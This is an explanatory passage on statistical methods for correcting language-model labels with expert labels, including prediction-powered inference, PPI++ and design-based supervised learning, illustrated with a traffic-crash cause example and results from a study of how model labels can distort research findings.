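Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't need separate error rates. It takes the model's average over a large set of unlabelled cases and corrects it by the model's average error on a smaller, labelled set. For a share or any other average,

estimate = average of the model's answers on the N unlabelled cases + average of (expert's label − model's answer) on the n labelled cases

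where "inattention" counts as 1 and any other cause as 0. Suppose the lab has 1,500 more crashes in addition to the 200 in the table, and the model blames inattention for 78% of them. In the labelled set, it wrongly answered "inattention" 58 times and wrongly gave another cause 5 times. The average error is (5 − 58)/200 = −0.265, so the estimate is 0.78 − 0.265, or 51.5%.

The margin of error for this estimate is about 7.2 points. But the experts' 200 labels alone give the same estimate, 51.5% (103/200), with a margin of 6.9 points. Adding the model's answers on 1,500 more crashes made the estimate slightly less precise because the model was so often wrong.

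*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by giving the model's answers a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. At 0, only the experts' labels count. In the example, the best weight is about 0.45 and the margin falls to 6.3 points. A better model would reduce the margin far more. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.40, the original method would have a margin of about 4.5 points, about the same as labelling 465 crashes without a model.

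The method makes no assumption about how the model works, or even that it is any good. What it does need is that:

- the labelled crashes are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones;
- nobody used those labels to train the model or choose its prompt;
- the experts' labels are correct.

Labelling only serious crashes because they have the best files would break the first condition, as would using labels from one segment to correct the results for another. The method also corrects only the total, so the 58 drivers whom the model wrongly called inattentive would still have the wrong cause recorded for their crashes.

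### When model labels decide a research finding

A false difference like the one between day and night can easily become a published result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this might happen. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 labelling tasks in published social science. They tested each of 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups once with the human labels and once with each model's labels. One such hypothesis might be that one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's.

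Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models in the comparison, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, conclusions based on GPT-4o's labels were wrong 31% of the time, compared with 37% for Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the freeway model, and 53% for random labels. On one task, even labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time.

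Someone who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, by choosing among the 18 models and a handful of prompts for each task. A lab should therefore fix the model, prompt and definitions of causes before running the test, and report every version it tried.

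They also tested ways to repair the results with expert labels. One is design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). In its simplest form, it replaces each expert-labelled case with

corrected value = model's answer + (expert's label − model's answer) / chance of being in the expert's sample

and leaves the other cases as they are. If experts label one crash in ten and reject the model's "inattention" for one of them, its value becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. The large negative number offsets similar mistakes among the nine in ten crashes that no expert checked. The researcher then runs the usual analysis on the corrected values. The method needs no assumption about the model's errors, but the lab must know each crash's chance of selection, and no crash can have a chance of zero.

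In Baumann and colleagues' tests, this kind of correction greatly reduced false findings, but it also missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels did. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels worked best on average, with about 20% of conclusions wrong. With only 100 human labels, the rate of false findings was around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for the uncorrected mix.

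In theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the labels alone, but these results suggest that a lab shouldn't count on it. The comparison may also overstate the value of human labels, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. Experts disagree about crashes so often that a lab doing the same would discard many of the hard cases.

### Facts that no label can supply

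Two blind raters with the full police file on the invented Saturday crash would probably answer "undetermined", because only the phone data and the car's log show that the driver was typing a message. If the raters saw just the coded fields, they might guess inattention, as the model would. Their agreement would show only that people and models make the same guess from the same limited record, though it would look like confirmation. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, describes a similar problem, in which a model appears accurate because it reproduces the biases of past diagnoses.

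The number of undetermined crashes is useful because it shows how uncertain each cause's share is. Suppose experts find inattention in 70 of 200 crashes, another cause in 50, and can't determine the other 80. The true share of inattention is anywhere from 35% (70/200) to 75% (150/200). Dropping the 80 gives 58% (70/120), but that is right only if the undetermined crashes have the same mix of causes as the rest. They probably don't, because inattention is harder to detect after a crash than alcohol, which shows up in a blood test.

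To narrow this range, the lab needs new evidence, such as phone records, data from the cars or interviews, for at least a random subset of the undetermined crashes. More raters, a larger sample or prediction-powered inference won't narrow it. If investigators could settle 20 of the 80 undetermined crashes and found inattention in 14, the best estimate for the whole sample would be (70 + 0.7 × 80)/200, or 63%. That estimate would be based on evidence of what the drivers did, though it would still be rough because the subset is so small.
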